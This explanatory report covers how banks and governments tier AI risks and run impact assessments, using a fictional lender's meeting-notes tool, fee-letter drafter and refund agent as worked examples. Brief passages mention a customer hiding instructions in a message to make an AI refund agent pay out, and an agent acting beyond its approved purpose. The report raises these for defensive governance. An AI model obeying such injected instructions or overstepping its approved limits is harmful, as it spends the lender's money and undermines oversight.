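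The bans have applied since February 2025. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in the National Law Review, that law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the start dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. From 2 December 2026, the law also bans AI-generated child sexual abuse material and AI-generated intimate imagery of people who haven't consented to it. If the lender operated in Europe, its old credit score would be a high-risk system, with duties starting in December 2027.

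The Act also has a tier based on the model itself. Suppliers of general-purpose models have had their own duties since August 2025, with heavier duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). It makes sense to place these duties on the supplier because the lender can't change how the supplier trained the model.

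A deployer can become a provider, however. If the lender used its letter-writing model to judge applicants' creditworthiness, the Act would treat the lender as the provider of a high-risk system, and the lender would have far more to document and test. An informal change of use could therefore change the lender's legal role as well as the tool's risk tier.

The refund agent shows why an EU risk class can't replace an internal tier. Paying small refunds isn't on the high-risk list, so the agent would probably face only transparency duties, even though it is the only tool that spends the lender's money on its own. The Act's high-risk class covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and leaves deployers to manage their own losses.

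The US government sets a single risk threshold for its own agencies. In memorandum M-25-21, of April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget defined a use as "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. High-impact uses need testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, trained staff, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. One threshold is easier to run than four tiers, but much then depends on the meaning of "principal basis". If an official reads a generated summary of a benefits claim and then decides the claim, the agency can argue that the official's judgement is the principal basis, but that argument looks weak if officials go along with the summary 99 times in 100.

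The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, proposed a different approach in a November 2025 consultation paper, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Financial institutions would assess each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and the institution's reliance on it. Reliance includes how much the tool does by itself and how much people check it. Complexity is an unusual criterion because the nature or novelty of the technology can raise the rating separately from the harm a mistake could do.

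### How generative AI fell outside the American model rules

American banks had a tiering system for models long before chatbots. On 4 April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance known as SR 11-7, which defined a model as a quantitative method that uses theories and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A loan score fits this definition exactly. Under the guidance, banks kept inventories of their models, had independent people validate them and put the most work into those that mattered most.

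On 17 April 2026, the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which they issued jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The OCC (2026) published the same guidance as Bulletin 2026-13, in which it also withdrew 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

SR 26-2 separates a model's inherent risk from its materiality. Inherent risk rises with complexity, poor data and the number of assumptions. Materiality depends on exposure (how much business relies on the model's output) and purpose (such as meeting a regulatory requirement). If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may need to do little more than list it and watch for changes that would make it material. More material models warrant closer oversight, so a complicated model that nobody relies on can remain in a low tier.

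In a footnote, the Federal Reserve and its partners exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving". They add that a bank's existing risk-management and governance practices should guide its controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover. Older kinds of AI remain in scope, so SR 26-2 would cover the lender's loan score but not the model that writes its letters.

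Even without the footnote, the letters would be an awkward fit, because SR 26-2 still defines a model by its quantitative estimates, and a paragraph about overdraft fees isn't a quantitative estimate. The model does estimate the probability of each word, but the bank doesn't rely on those estimates.

*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, argued that the exclusion left bankers to sort out many concerns about AI, especially agents, themselves. That describes the footnote fairly, though banks weren't under firm rules before it either. Regulators expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they say they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices.

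### The OCC's framework for "Super Intelligence"

The OCC returned to the subject on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), also known as Bulletin 2026-54, which announces a framework to help examiners evaluate banks' use of AI in ordinary business. The name is misleading to readers who know "superintelligence" in its older sense of a machine far more capable than people. The OCC explains in a footnote to the framework that "Super Intelligence" covers the technologies that federal law previously called artificial intelligence, along with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term therefore includes a chatbot that answers staff questions about holiday leave. The OCC takes it from Executive Order 14434.

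The OCC's supervisory framework for "super intelligence" isn't binding on banks. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it even to assess themselves. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), a law firm's commentary, points to the framework's permissive wording, such as what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. The framework applies only to national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches and agencies of foreign banks, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026).

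Banks will read the OCC's framework anyway because it tells them what an examiner may ask, but departing from it carries limited risk. Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) explains that, under standards in force since 2 November, a departure alone does not allow an examiner to issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal demand that a bank fix something. The examiner must find an actual breach of banking-related law or an imprudent practice that meets set criteria for material financial risk. A bank whose AI agent sends customers false fee information could meet the first condition under existing consumer law.

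The framework has 16 components in six groups, which the OCC calls pillars: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Tiering belongs to the risk pillar. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists the factors a bank could weigh for each use:

- the consequence of the decision, and whether anyone can reverse it;
- the effect on customers and finances;
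- the tool's autonomy and the scope of its permissions;
- the sensitivity of the data;
- explainability, and provenance (where the model comes from);
- its dependence on other systems.

Crowell & Moring also reproduce the four tiers, which the OCC offers only as illustrations:

| Tier | Typical profile | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts directly with full or partial autonomy; hard or impossible to reverse; large effect on customers or finances | Autonomous payment agent; real-time credit decisions; releasing fraud holds; market access |
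| 2, high | Acts directly, or carries great weight in a decision, while a person monitors it; moderate to high effect | AI-assisted underwriting; messages that an agent sends to customers; handling money-laundering alerts; code help that changes internal code or data access |
| 3, moderate | Supports a decision, with mandatory human approval; limited sensitive data; reversible | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos; research with an agent's help |
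| 4, low | No customer or financial data; no direct action; people fully in control | Internal productivity tools; general code assistance; general staff questions |

Code assistance appears in both Tier 2 and Tier 4 because the scheme rates uses rather than tools. The same tool is low-risk when it suggests a formula to a programmer and high-risk when it helps change who can read the bank's data. A bank that listed it in the inventory as "coding assistant" and gave it one tier would misclassify one of the two uses.

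The OCC doesn't say how to combine the factors. According to a November 2026 analysis in the National Law Review, there is no compulsory scoring formula and there are no fixed controls for each tier. Two banks could therefore put the same use in different tiers without either making a mistake. This flexibility suits banks of different sizes, but it makes tiers hard to compare across banks.

### One framework or a separate one

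In the OCC's view, AI can introduce or amplify risks that banks already manage, such as credit, compliance and operational risk. It tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category, and says banks needn't define separately how much AI risk they will accept (their risk appetite).

There is a strong case for a common risk scale based on consequences. A wrong fee in a letter is a consumer-protection problem whether an employee or a model wrote it, and the bank already has people responsible for consumer protection. If it also created an AI department with its own scale, two teams would assess the same letter, perhaps rate it differently, and each assume the other had dealt with it. Someone would also have to decide what counts as AI before either team could begin. The office program with a writing assistant might qualify one month and not the next, and the crude refund script might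 never qualify. A common scale covers both without anyone having to define AI first.

The case for separate rules starts with banks' existing definitions. SR 11-7 was broad and well established, but regulators left generative AI out of its replacement rather than stretch the definition of a model to cover it. Existing procedures can also be unsuitable for the new tools without their owners noticing. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises that validation at a single point in time may not be enough when outputs vary or a supplier changes the model. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* favours technology-neutral supervision but reports that the OCC acknowledges controls for traditional technologies may not adequately address the risks of generative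 and agentic AI.

Outdated categories have hurt finance before. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) argues that markets and regulators contributed significantly to the 2008 financial crisis by treating everything rated AAA as low-risk, from corporate debt to complicated products built from pools of mortgages. A bank would make a similar mistake if it classified both a spell-checker and an AI agent that makes payments as "software".

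The AAA example supports finer distinctions between risks more than it supports a separate AI category. The AAA label was a problem because it covered very different risks, and an "AI risk" label would do the same, covering both meeting notes and autonomous payments. A bank can make finer distinctions inside its existing categories.

In practice, the OCC draws on both sides, rejecting a separate category but writing 16 components, a set of tiers and a glossary for this technology alone. The point about risk appetite is also less strict than it sounds, because Morrison Foerster report that the framework's governance component lets a board set an AI risk appetite if it wants one. The two sides still disagree, mostly about who owns the risk and where it appears in reports.

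Giving existing risk teams additional questions about generative AI seems better than creating a single AI group. For example, a customer might hide instructions in a message to make an AI refund agent pay out. A fraud team used to forged documents may not think of this attack, and a cybersecurity team may not regard a polite message as an intrusion. A separate list of questions prompts someone to ask about the attack, and assigning it to the fraud team, which already has investigators and a budget, makes someone responsible for dealing with it. A small organisation with neither team may reasonably prefer a single AI group, at least at first.

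The framework was only weeks old when the law firms wrote about it, so nobody could yet test this with results. The OCC also has not ended duplication between regulators. Mayer Brown call the OCC the first federal bank regulator to publish a framework specific to AI, and Crowell & Moring note that the Conference of State Bank Supervisors had released its own in September. Two banks using the same model from the same supplier may face examiners who work from different documents.

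### Where the lender's three uses land

Suppose the lender is a national bank and borrows the OCC's tiers for its own purposes.

Use A, the meeting notes, belongs in Tier 4 with other internal productivity tools only if it isn't exposed to customer or financial data. Notes of a meeting about office parking meet that condition, but the credit committee discusses named borrowers, so its notes are closer to the document summaries in Tier 3. The lender could split the use into two entries in its inventory, or keep the tool out of credit meetings. The second option is simpler if somebody enforces it.

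Use B, the replies about fees, is harder to place in a tier. An employee approves every draft, which matches the mandatory human approval in Tier 3, but the subject matter suggests Tier 2. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) notes that the OCC specifically flags false statements about fees and rates, and puts messages that an agent sends to customers in Tier 2.

The lender would be giving use B a lower tier because people review the letters, but a lower tier would mean less testing of whether the review works. If reviewers approve drafts without reading them, the reason for the lower tier disappears, and the lender would be less likely to find out. A safer method is to set the tier as though nobody reviewed the output, and then count review as one of the controls that the tier requires. On that basis, use B belongs in Tier 2. The OCC does allow banks to consider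 the degree of human oversight when they classify a use, but if the lender does this, it should at least have evidence of the quality of that oversight first.

Use C, the refund agent, most resembles the autonomous payment agent in Tier 1. A single $50 refund is hardly a "large effect", but the agent can repeat a mistake as often as customers ask, and the lender will struggle to recover the money. Tier 1 is the better answer until the lender has a limit on total refunds and staff who watch the payments and have the power to stop them. Together, those two controls would make a reasonable case for Tier 2.

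Uses B and C both come out one level higher than in the lender's own scoring, which rated them "moderate" and "high". The lender's four factors described a single mistake and left out volume. At 10,000 letters a month, even a modest harm can affect many people, so the lender should add volume to its questionnaire.

The three uses run on one model but need different tiers because they differ in the data the model receives, the systems it can access and what people do with its output. The model still needs its own entry. If the supplier issues a new version, the lender should plan its checks around the highest-tier use, since a change that is harmless for the parking notes might affect refunds. The Federal Reserve addresses the same concern in SR 26-2, asking banks to consider risk in aggregate, including several models' reliance on common data or methods.

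Any of these tiers can also go out of date. According to Mayer Brown, the OCC suggests that a use approved for internal research may need another review before customers see the results. The lender needs a way to notice when a use has changed, such as software permissions that block the new use until somebody changes the tier.

### Should poor understanding raise the tier?

Generative models are harder to understand than loan-scoring models, and official schemes disagree about whether this should raise their risk tier. Singapore's regulator proposed counting complexity as a factor. The OCC gives more weight to consequences than to technical sophistication, but it also lists explainability and provenance, so a deployer's limited understanding of a model can still affect its rating. SR 26-2 takes a middle position, in which complexity adds to inherent risk but does not make an immaterial model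 material.

Poor understanding of a model should clearly raise its risk tier when an American lender uses it to decide on applications. Lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision in an adverse action notice. Legal 500 explains that the OCC's explainability factor concerns whether the bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough for such duties. A lender that can't say why a model rejected someone may break the law even if the rejection was sensible.

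For other uses, a rough calculation helps. The expected harm in a month is

number of outputs × error rate × harm per error

The lender understands the error rate least, so it can check whether its decision would change across the range of error rates it can't yet rule out.

The tests required by a higher tier couldn't affect the decision about the parking notes. Even if every set of notes contained a mistake, the result would be some irritation and a few corrected emails. If the lender raised the tier of every generative tool, it would pay for these tests and have less to spend on the refund agent.

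The lender can make the refund agent's error rate matter less by capping total refunds. With 2,000 requests a month and no cap, the worst case is $100,000. If ordinary software stops the payments at $5,000 a month, the lender can't lose more than that in refunds, however badly the agent performs. The cap doesn't help customers who are wrongly refused, though. How many there are still depends on how well the agent works, so not knowing its error rate remains a reason for caution about refusals.

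Not knowing the error rate matters most for the letters. A wrong fee in all 10,000 replies would be a disaster, while a wrong fee in one in 1,000 would leave the lender with ten customers to apologise to and repay. Either is possible until someone tests the tool, so the lender should start use B in the higher tier and treat that placement as provisional. If it checked 3,000 letters and found no errors, the rule of thumb used earlier would put the upper limit at about ten wrong letters a month. The lender could then consider a lower tier for letters like those it sampled. It would have to reconsider if the supplier changed the model, because the sample came from the old one.

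So poor understanding should raise a tier when the missing knowledge could change the decision, and a blanket increase for generative AI is too crude. The main objection to this rule is that the lender must know what harm each output could do. The parking notes seem harmless, for example, but a dismissed employee's lawyer could ask for them and find that the model attributed a manager's remark to the wrong person. The formula only accounts for harms that someone has already thought of, and the tool's owner is unlikely to discover others by completing a four-question form.

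## Impact assessments for tools without a fixed purpose

A short tiering questionnaire can miss harms, so organisations use an impact assessment to look for them more thoroughly. Most assessments start from the tool's purpose and base the other answers on it, which works well for a credit score. A general assistant has no single purpose, so those answers have little basis.

### The steps for a tool with one job

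The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) takes Australian officials through twelve sections, the first four of which form a short "threshold" assessment. According to Australian Government Architecture's *AI impact assessment tool*, non-corporate Commonwealth entities (broadly, departments and agencies that are legally part of the government) must assess every AI use that falls within government policy. The lender has no such duty, but its loan score illustrates how the steps fit together.

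The assessor starts by describing the problem, and the agency advises against mentioning AI at this point. The lender might write that loan officers judge similar applicants differently and take four days to reply. It then describes how the score would help and what else could, such as a printed table of points that officers add up by hand. The agency notes that alternatives without AI may be cheaper, safer or more reliable.

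Next the assessor lists the people the tool may affect, ideally in a workshop with a varied group of colleagues. For the loan score, the list includes applicants, joint borrowers and loan officers. For each category of risk, the assessor then judges how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, and looks up the rating in a matrix. These ratings describe inherent risk, the level with only the organisation's standard controls in place. The highest becomes the overall rating, so lower ratings can't offset a serious risk.

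If every risk is low, the assessor can recommend ending the assessment there. An approving officer must review and agree with this recommendation. If any risk is above low, the organisation must complete the full assessment, narrow the use until the risks are low, or drop it. The full assessment covers safeguards, including fairness, privacy, testing and ways for people to contest a result.

### How Canada turns answers into a score

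The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is required for federal systems that make or support administrative decisions. It has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation.

| Area | Questions | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
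| **Total risk** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 |
| **Total mitigation** | **41** | **77** |

The department divides its risk score by 169, after deducting 15% from the score if it earned at least 80% of the mitigation points. A result of up to 25% puts the system in Level I (little or no impact), up to 50% in Level II, up to 75% in Level III and anything higher in Level IV.

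Suppose a system has 90 risk points, which is 53% of the maximum and therefore Level III. The deduction requires 80% of the 77 available mitigation points, or 61.6, so a department with 61 gets no deduction. With 62, the system's risk score falls to 76.5, or 45%, which puts it in Level II. One mitigation point can therefore reduce the peer review and human involvement that the government requires. Any threshold has this effect, but a team just below this one has an obvious reason to find another point.

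The rule for unknown answers is a bigger problem for generative AI. The Secretariat tells departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency gives nearly the opposite advice, telling assessors to choose the higher rating when they are uncertain or disagree.

A department that buys a closed model might be unable to answer five questions, each worth zero to four points. If its other answers total 80 points, the system scores 47%, which is Level II. If the true answers to those five questions were the worst possible, it would score 100 points, or 59%, which is Level III. The model therefore appears safer when the supplier discloses less. The Australian rule avoids this, but assessors who applied it to every unknown would rate nearly all generative tools as high-risk and learn little from the ratings. The Treasury Board of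 Canada Secretariat reduces this problem by telling departments to complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before launch, when they should know more.

Departments must publish the final results. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) recounts that officials have revised the criteria and the scoring since 2019. Scores from different years may therefore not be comparable.

### The international standard and the EU's two assessments

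ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, is voluntary guidance for any organisation and does not include a score. Assessors document a system's intended uses, unintended uses and reasonably foreseeable misuse, which makes the standard a better starting point for a general assistant than a form with one box for purpose. Each organisation sets its own thresholds for sensitive uses, so two companies can follow the standard and reach different conclusions about the same tool.

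The EU requires two impact assessments, which have different triggers. Under Article 27 of the AI Act, some deployers of high-risk systems must carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment. They describe the process in which they will use the system, how long and how often they will use it, the groups it may affect, the specific harms those groups may face, the human oversight, and what they will do if something goes wrong. Under Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must carry out a data-protection impact assessment when its use of personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights. It must explain why the processing is necessary and proportionate to its purpose.

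| Assessment | Who must do it | Result | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's | Federal departments, for automated administrative decisions | Score and one of four levels | The public |
| Australia's | Commonwealth bodies, for uses within the AI policy | Highest risk rating, then a full assessment if medium or above | The agency's approving officer |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Nobody; voluntary | Written record | Whoever the organisation chooses |
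| EU fundamental rights | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers that judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance | Written record | The market surveillance authority, which receives the results |
| EU data protection | Any organisation whose data processing is likely to be high-risk | Written record | The data-protection authority, if a high risk remains |

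If the lender operated in the EU, its loan score would need a fundamental-rights assessment once the postponed high-risk duties begin in December 2027. The fee letters wouldn't need one, because answering questions about fees isn't a high-risk use. But the letters contain personal data, so the lender would have to consider a data-protection assessment before sending the first letter.

### Where the forms stop working

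Suppose the lender gives all its staff a general assistant built on the same model. The business owner writes that its purpose is "to improve productivity". This is true but rules out no use. It also gives the assessor no way to compare alternatives, because a better search engine might replace one use and a temporary typist another. The people affected could be colleagues, applicants, customers in debt or the subjects of a disciplinary inquiry, depending on what staff type.

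The likelihood of harm is no easier to judge, because it depends on how often staff use the assistant for each task and how often the model gets that task wrong. The lender has neither figure for uses that staff haven't thought of yet. Canada's questionnaire has one question about the decision that a system makes or supports. For the assistant, the answer might be "none" one day and "whether to extend an overdraft" another. An assessor who answers for the lowest-risk use will overlook the overdraft decision, but answering for the highest-risk use will impose excessive controls on tasks such as writing a lunch invitation.

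Weak answers about purpose used to matter less because a tool's design limited what it could do. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a machine-learning model that helps sort a backlog of employment insurance recalculations. When asked how it would confine the system to the needs it had identified, the department began its answer by stressing strict adherence to Treasury Board guidelines, without naming a boundary that anyone could test. But a model built to prioritise insurance cases can't start writing to claimants just because an official asks it to, whereas a general assistant has no such built-in limit.

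The usual triggers for a new assessment also miss this kind of change. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to update an assessment on a schedule and when a system's functionality or scope changes, and the Australian guidance also mentions new data sources and user groups. Project managers normally know about such changes because they have to pay for them. But an employee can paste a complaint into the assistant and ask whether the customer deserves compensation without any change to the assistant's functionality.

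### One assessment for the platform and a short one for each use

A practical solution is to assess the shared platform once, then do a short assessment of each substantial use. The platform assessment covers facts that are the same for every use, such as where the supplier stores data, how it evaluated the model and how it numbers new versions. The short assessment covers the task, the people it affects, the harms and the safeguards.

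Australia's Digital Transformation Agency permits something similar for general-purpose products such as Microsoft Copilot. Its *Appendix A* lets agencies either treat the whole product as one complex use, with controls for its highest risk, or treat each use separately, with its own owner and, if it falls within the policy, an entry in the internal register. The first option is simple but puts strict controls on trivial uses. The second matches controls to risk but repeats the same questions about the supplier for each use, although assessing in two layers avoids most of that repetition.

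Assessing the platform once and then each use briefly can save a lot of time. In a hypothetical organisation where a full assessment takes 40 hours, assessing 30 uses separately would take 1,200 hours. A thorough 60-hour platform assessment plus 30 short ones of four hours each would take 180. An organisation that fully assesses every use will probably end up with a queue, and staff won't wait in it for long.

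With two layers of assessment, each team can assume that the other has dealt with a problem. The platform team may approve the supplier's data storage on the assumption that nobody will enter customer records, while the letters team assumes that the approval covers them. The platform assessment should therefore end with a list of conditions, and each use owner should confirm them in writing or ask for a change.

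Some uses don't need even the short form. The Australian policy excludes incidental uses, such as grammar checks in ordinary office software. It covers uses that meet any of several tests, including whether they could cause more than insignificant harm, materially influence administrative decisions, or involve personal data. Another test is whether the public may interact with the AI or its output, or be significantly affected, "without human review". On its own, that test would exclude use B because an employee approves each letter. The personal-data test does cover use B, so an organisation adopting these criteria should adopt all of them.

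### Purpose statements that somebody can test

The OCC framework that supplied the lender's risk tiers begins with a defined purpose. Mayer Brown quote its suggestion that banks state boundaries "in terms that can be tested rather than as a general capability description". A bank may record what a system is and isn't for, who or what may invoke it, which data and systems it may access, and when a person must review or suspend it. The OCC also suggests separating actions that an agent can take alone from those for which it must seek approval, abstain or pass the case on.

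"Supports customer service" describes a capability but gives a tester no limits to check. A testable version for the lender's refund agent (use C) might read: "The agent may refund a fee of up to $50 to the customer who paid it, if the fee was charged in the last 90 days. It may not refund interest, change account details or discuss a legal claim. It must pass the case to staff after two refunds to one customer in a year." A tester can request a $51 refund, or a third refund within a year, and check how the agent responds. Most of these limits can also become software rules, which apply even when the model fails to follow its instructions.

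The OCC adds that a bank may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. This seems harsh when an agent has just helped a customer, but a manager who excuses every overstep that turns out well will act on the problem only after one loses money. Mayer Brown advise banks to put the same limits in the supplier's contract. For example, an agent may answer account inquiries and book appointments but may not waive fees, issue refunds or accept liability. They also recommend keeping the contract consistent with the bank's inventory, since an agent can't stay within its approved purpose if the two documents describe different purposes.

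Requiring precise purposes can defeat the point of buying a general tool, because staff often discover good uses that no committee would have listed. For an office assistant, the lender can leave the task open and limit data, recipients and effects instead. Staff may then use it for anything, provided that they enter no customer data, send no output outside the company and don't use it to decide anything about a person. The lender can check whether staff meet each condition, and nobody has to fill in a form to write a lunch invitation.

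### Rules for staff and triggers for a new assessment

Staff won't read the platform assessment, so they need its conditions as an acceptable-use policy, a short set of rules about which tools they may use, for what purposes and with what information. "Never enter an account number" is a clearer rule than "Use AI responsibly", and software can help enforce it. An employee who pastes in a customer's bank statement to read it faster may think that is responsible use.

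The policy should also say when staff must disclose their use of AI. The OCC discloses its own use in a footnote to its framework, explaining that it prepared the text with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

The most useful part of the policy may be an easy way to propose a new use. The lender could ask four questions:

- Will anyone outside the company see the output?
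- Does the task involve personal or confidential data?
- Will the output influence a decision about a person?
- Can the tool change a record, send a message or spend money?

Any "yes" leads to the short assessment. The same questions apply to existing uses, and if an answer changes from no to yes, the owner must reassess the use before continuing. A large increase in volume should also trigger reassessment, because a use approved for 20 letters a month carries different risks at 10,000. A new model version needs its own checks, which belong to change management.

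The move from internal to customer-facing use needs particular attention because it can happen without anyone visibly deciding on it. Suppose a relationship manager finds the meeting notes from use A so clear that she sends a set to a business customer after a call, and her colleagues start doing the same. The approval assumed that readers had attended the meeting and could correct mistakes from memory. The customer may rely on a sentence in which the model turned "we could look at a lower rate" into an offer.

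A written rule wouldn't reliably stop her, since she probably doesn't think of forwarding notes as a new use of AI. The lender could label the notes "internal", block the tool from emailing outside addresses, and ask team leaders every three months what people now use it for. It could also sample staff prompts, but employees who expect their manager to read every prompt may start using AI on their own phones, which the lender can't monitor.

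### Tools that nobody approved

Surveys suggest that many employees already use AI in ways their employers have not approved. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne worked with the consultancy KPMG to survey more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Nearly half of the employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke company policy, including putting company information into public tools, and 57% said they had hidden their use of AI and presented its work as their own. In a Microsoft survey published in October 2025, 71% of British employees said they had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work, and 51% said they did so every week.

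These figures are good evidence that the practice is common, but they are a poor measure of the harm it does. Someone who once tidied up an email counts the same as someone who uploads customer files every day. People may not know what their employer has approved. In the Melbourne survey, only about two in five employees reported a workplace policy or guidance on generative AI, so some who admitted breaking policy were probably thinking of general rules about confidential data. Employees may also hide forbidden behaviour even in an anonymous survey. Microsoft sells an approved alternative to the consumer tools, so it benefits from a high number. The Melbourne team collected its answers between November 2024 and January 2025, so its results are weak evidence of how people use the agents now on sale.

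Even if the true share were a third of the reported one, an organisation that assessed only the tools in its inventory would miss a lot. Banning public tools protects the employer legally more than it changes what staff do, especially if they have no alternative. The lender would probably do better to provide an approved assistant, block uploads to other assistants on company computers, and let staff report past use without punishment. Those reports would show which tasks people most want help with, and so which uses to assess first.

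### Use B in two layers

For use B, the 10,000 monthly replies about fees, the platform assessment is already on file. It records that the supplier keeps prompts for 30 days, gives two weeks' notice of a new version and won't disclose its training data. The lender treats the undisclosed training data as an open risk and sets a condition that no use may rely on what the model learned in training for facts about the lender's products.

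The owner of use B then completes the short assessment. She describes the problem without mentioning AI: customers wait three days for an answer, and staff spend most of their time retyping the same information. To answer the question about alternatives, the lender counts last month's messages and finds that 6,000 of the 10,000 concerned five common fees, which a web page or a standard letter could explain. It decides to use standard letters for those and the model for the other 4,000, which reduces the exposure by 60% before it discusses any safeguards.

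The customers who write in are the most obvious people affected. Participants in a workshop add people who write in a second language, joint account holders who might see each other's information, and the employees whose names appear on the letters. A member of the complaints team points out that some customers mention a death or a lost job while asking about a fee. A letter that explained the fee correctly but ignored the death would be cruel, and the customer might miss help the lender offers to people in difficulty.

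That example changes the ranking of harms. If one letter in 1,000 contains a wrong fee and the average mistake costs $30, four customers lose $120 a month between them. If one message in 200 mentions serious hardship and the model fails to address half of those, ten customers a month miss help that might be worth $400 each, or $4,000 in total. The owner had been worrying about confabulated fees, but on these assumptions factually correct letters that overlook hardship do more harm. Nobody knows the real rates yet, so the lender follows the Australian rule, gives both risks the higher rating and makes testing a condition of approval.

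The purpose statement follows from the harms. The model may draft answers about fees in the current schedule, which ordinary software inserts into the prompt. It may not promise a waiver, state what a customer owes or discuss a loan application. If the customer mentions a death, illness, job loss or complaint, or asks about a fee that isn't in the schedule, the model must send the message to staff without a draft. The tester can write 100 messages that mention hardship in different ways and count how many the model drafts a reply to instead of sending to staff.

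Legal 500 summarises the OCC's suggestions on false statements about fees. After an error, a bank may identify everyone affected, assess each customer's harm and independently verify that it has put things right. The lender can do this only if it keeps every letter with the model version and fee schedule used to produce it. The owner adds this record to the design as another safeguard, because it would be much harder to reconstruct afterwards.

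The risk function approves use B for six months and only for these 4,000 letters. If staff begin using the tool to explain why the lender refused a loan, the approval no longer applies, because refusal letters carry legal duties that nobody considered in this assessment.

### Whether assessments change anything

The fictional lender's assessment of use B improved the project because the lender had time to do it properly. Evidence from real organisations is less encouraging. In *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems at 70 Dutch public bodies and reported that the bodies hadn't assessed the risks of more than half of them. Only about 5% of the systems appeared in the public register of algorithms.

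In 2024, Joanna Redden of Western University and her colleagues published a register of roughly 300 government uses of AI in Canada. At the time, federal departments had published fewer than two dozen algorithmic impact assessments. These assessments are for administrative decisions, which many of the uses in the register don't make or support. The gap therefore shows how much government AI the scheme leaves out, not how many departments broke the rules. General assistants will often be among the uses left out.

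Organisations can easily avoid an assessment duty when they decide for themselves whether it applies and enforcement is light. New York City's Local Law 144 imposes a related duty, requiring employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an independent bias audit. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. They couldn't say how many of the others had broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their tool is covered. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors reviewing the same companies found at least 17 possible cases.

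People can also complete the form without thinking carefully, as the Canadian insurance answer suggests. Usability trials don't settle whether they will. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Testing an impact assessment tool for AI use cases* reports that 21 agencies tried a draft of Australia's tool in late 2024, before it was published, but they had volunteered, so they were probably keener than most.

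At least one company improved its assessment under pressure from a regulator. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, launched a chatbot called My AI in 2023 using OpenAI's technology, so it was a deployer in much the same position as the lender. In October 2023 the UK Information Commissioner's Office provisionally found that Snap hadn't adequately assessed the privacy risks, particularly to children. Snap carried out a more thorough review, and in 2024 the regulator closed the case, satisfied with the revised assessment and the safeguards. By then My AI had been available for more than a year. The assessment seems to have improved because the regulator could read and reject it, which fits the weaker results where nobody checks.

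Defenders reply that impact assessments are meant to do more than change the project being assessed. Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, argues that they should make organisations consider harms early and also create a record from which regulators and the public can learn. The second aim can succeed even when the first mostly fails. For example, outsiders can criticise the insurance answer only because the Canadian government published it.

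This is a strong argument for publishing assessments, and a weaker one for doing assessments that stay in a company's files. The lender's customers will never read the form for use B, but its auditor and examiner may, and a court could order the lender to produce it. That gives the people who fill it in some reason to be careful, but also a reason to write as little as possible. The lender can still check whether its process does anything by recording what each assessment changed, such as taking the 6,000 letters away from the model. If 30 assessments in a row changed nothing, the lender should suspect that the process isn't working before it concludes that the owners' plans needed no changes.

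## Testing before approval

After the impact assessment, the lender still did not know how often letters would state a wrong fee or overlook a customer in trouble, so it made approval of use B depend on tests. Banks already have a method for testing models before use, but regulators wrote it for models that produce numbers.

### Validating the loan score

SR 26-2, the American model-risk guidance of April 2026, does not cover generative AI, but it clearly describes what a validator does with an ordinary model. Before the model is first used, the validator mostly assesses its conceptual soundness and carries out outcomes analysis.

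To judge conceptual soundness, the validator examines how the builders designed the model, which data they chose, what they assumed and what they tested during development. With the loan score, she might discover that the builders used only data on borrowers from years of low unemployment. Outcomes analysis means comparing the model's output with what later happened. If the score predicted that 40 of 1,000 past borrowers would default and 90 did, the model clearly underestimated defaults.

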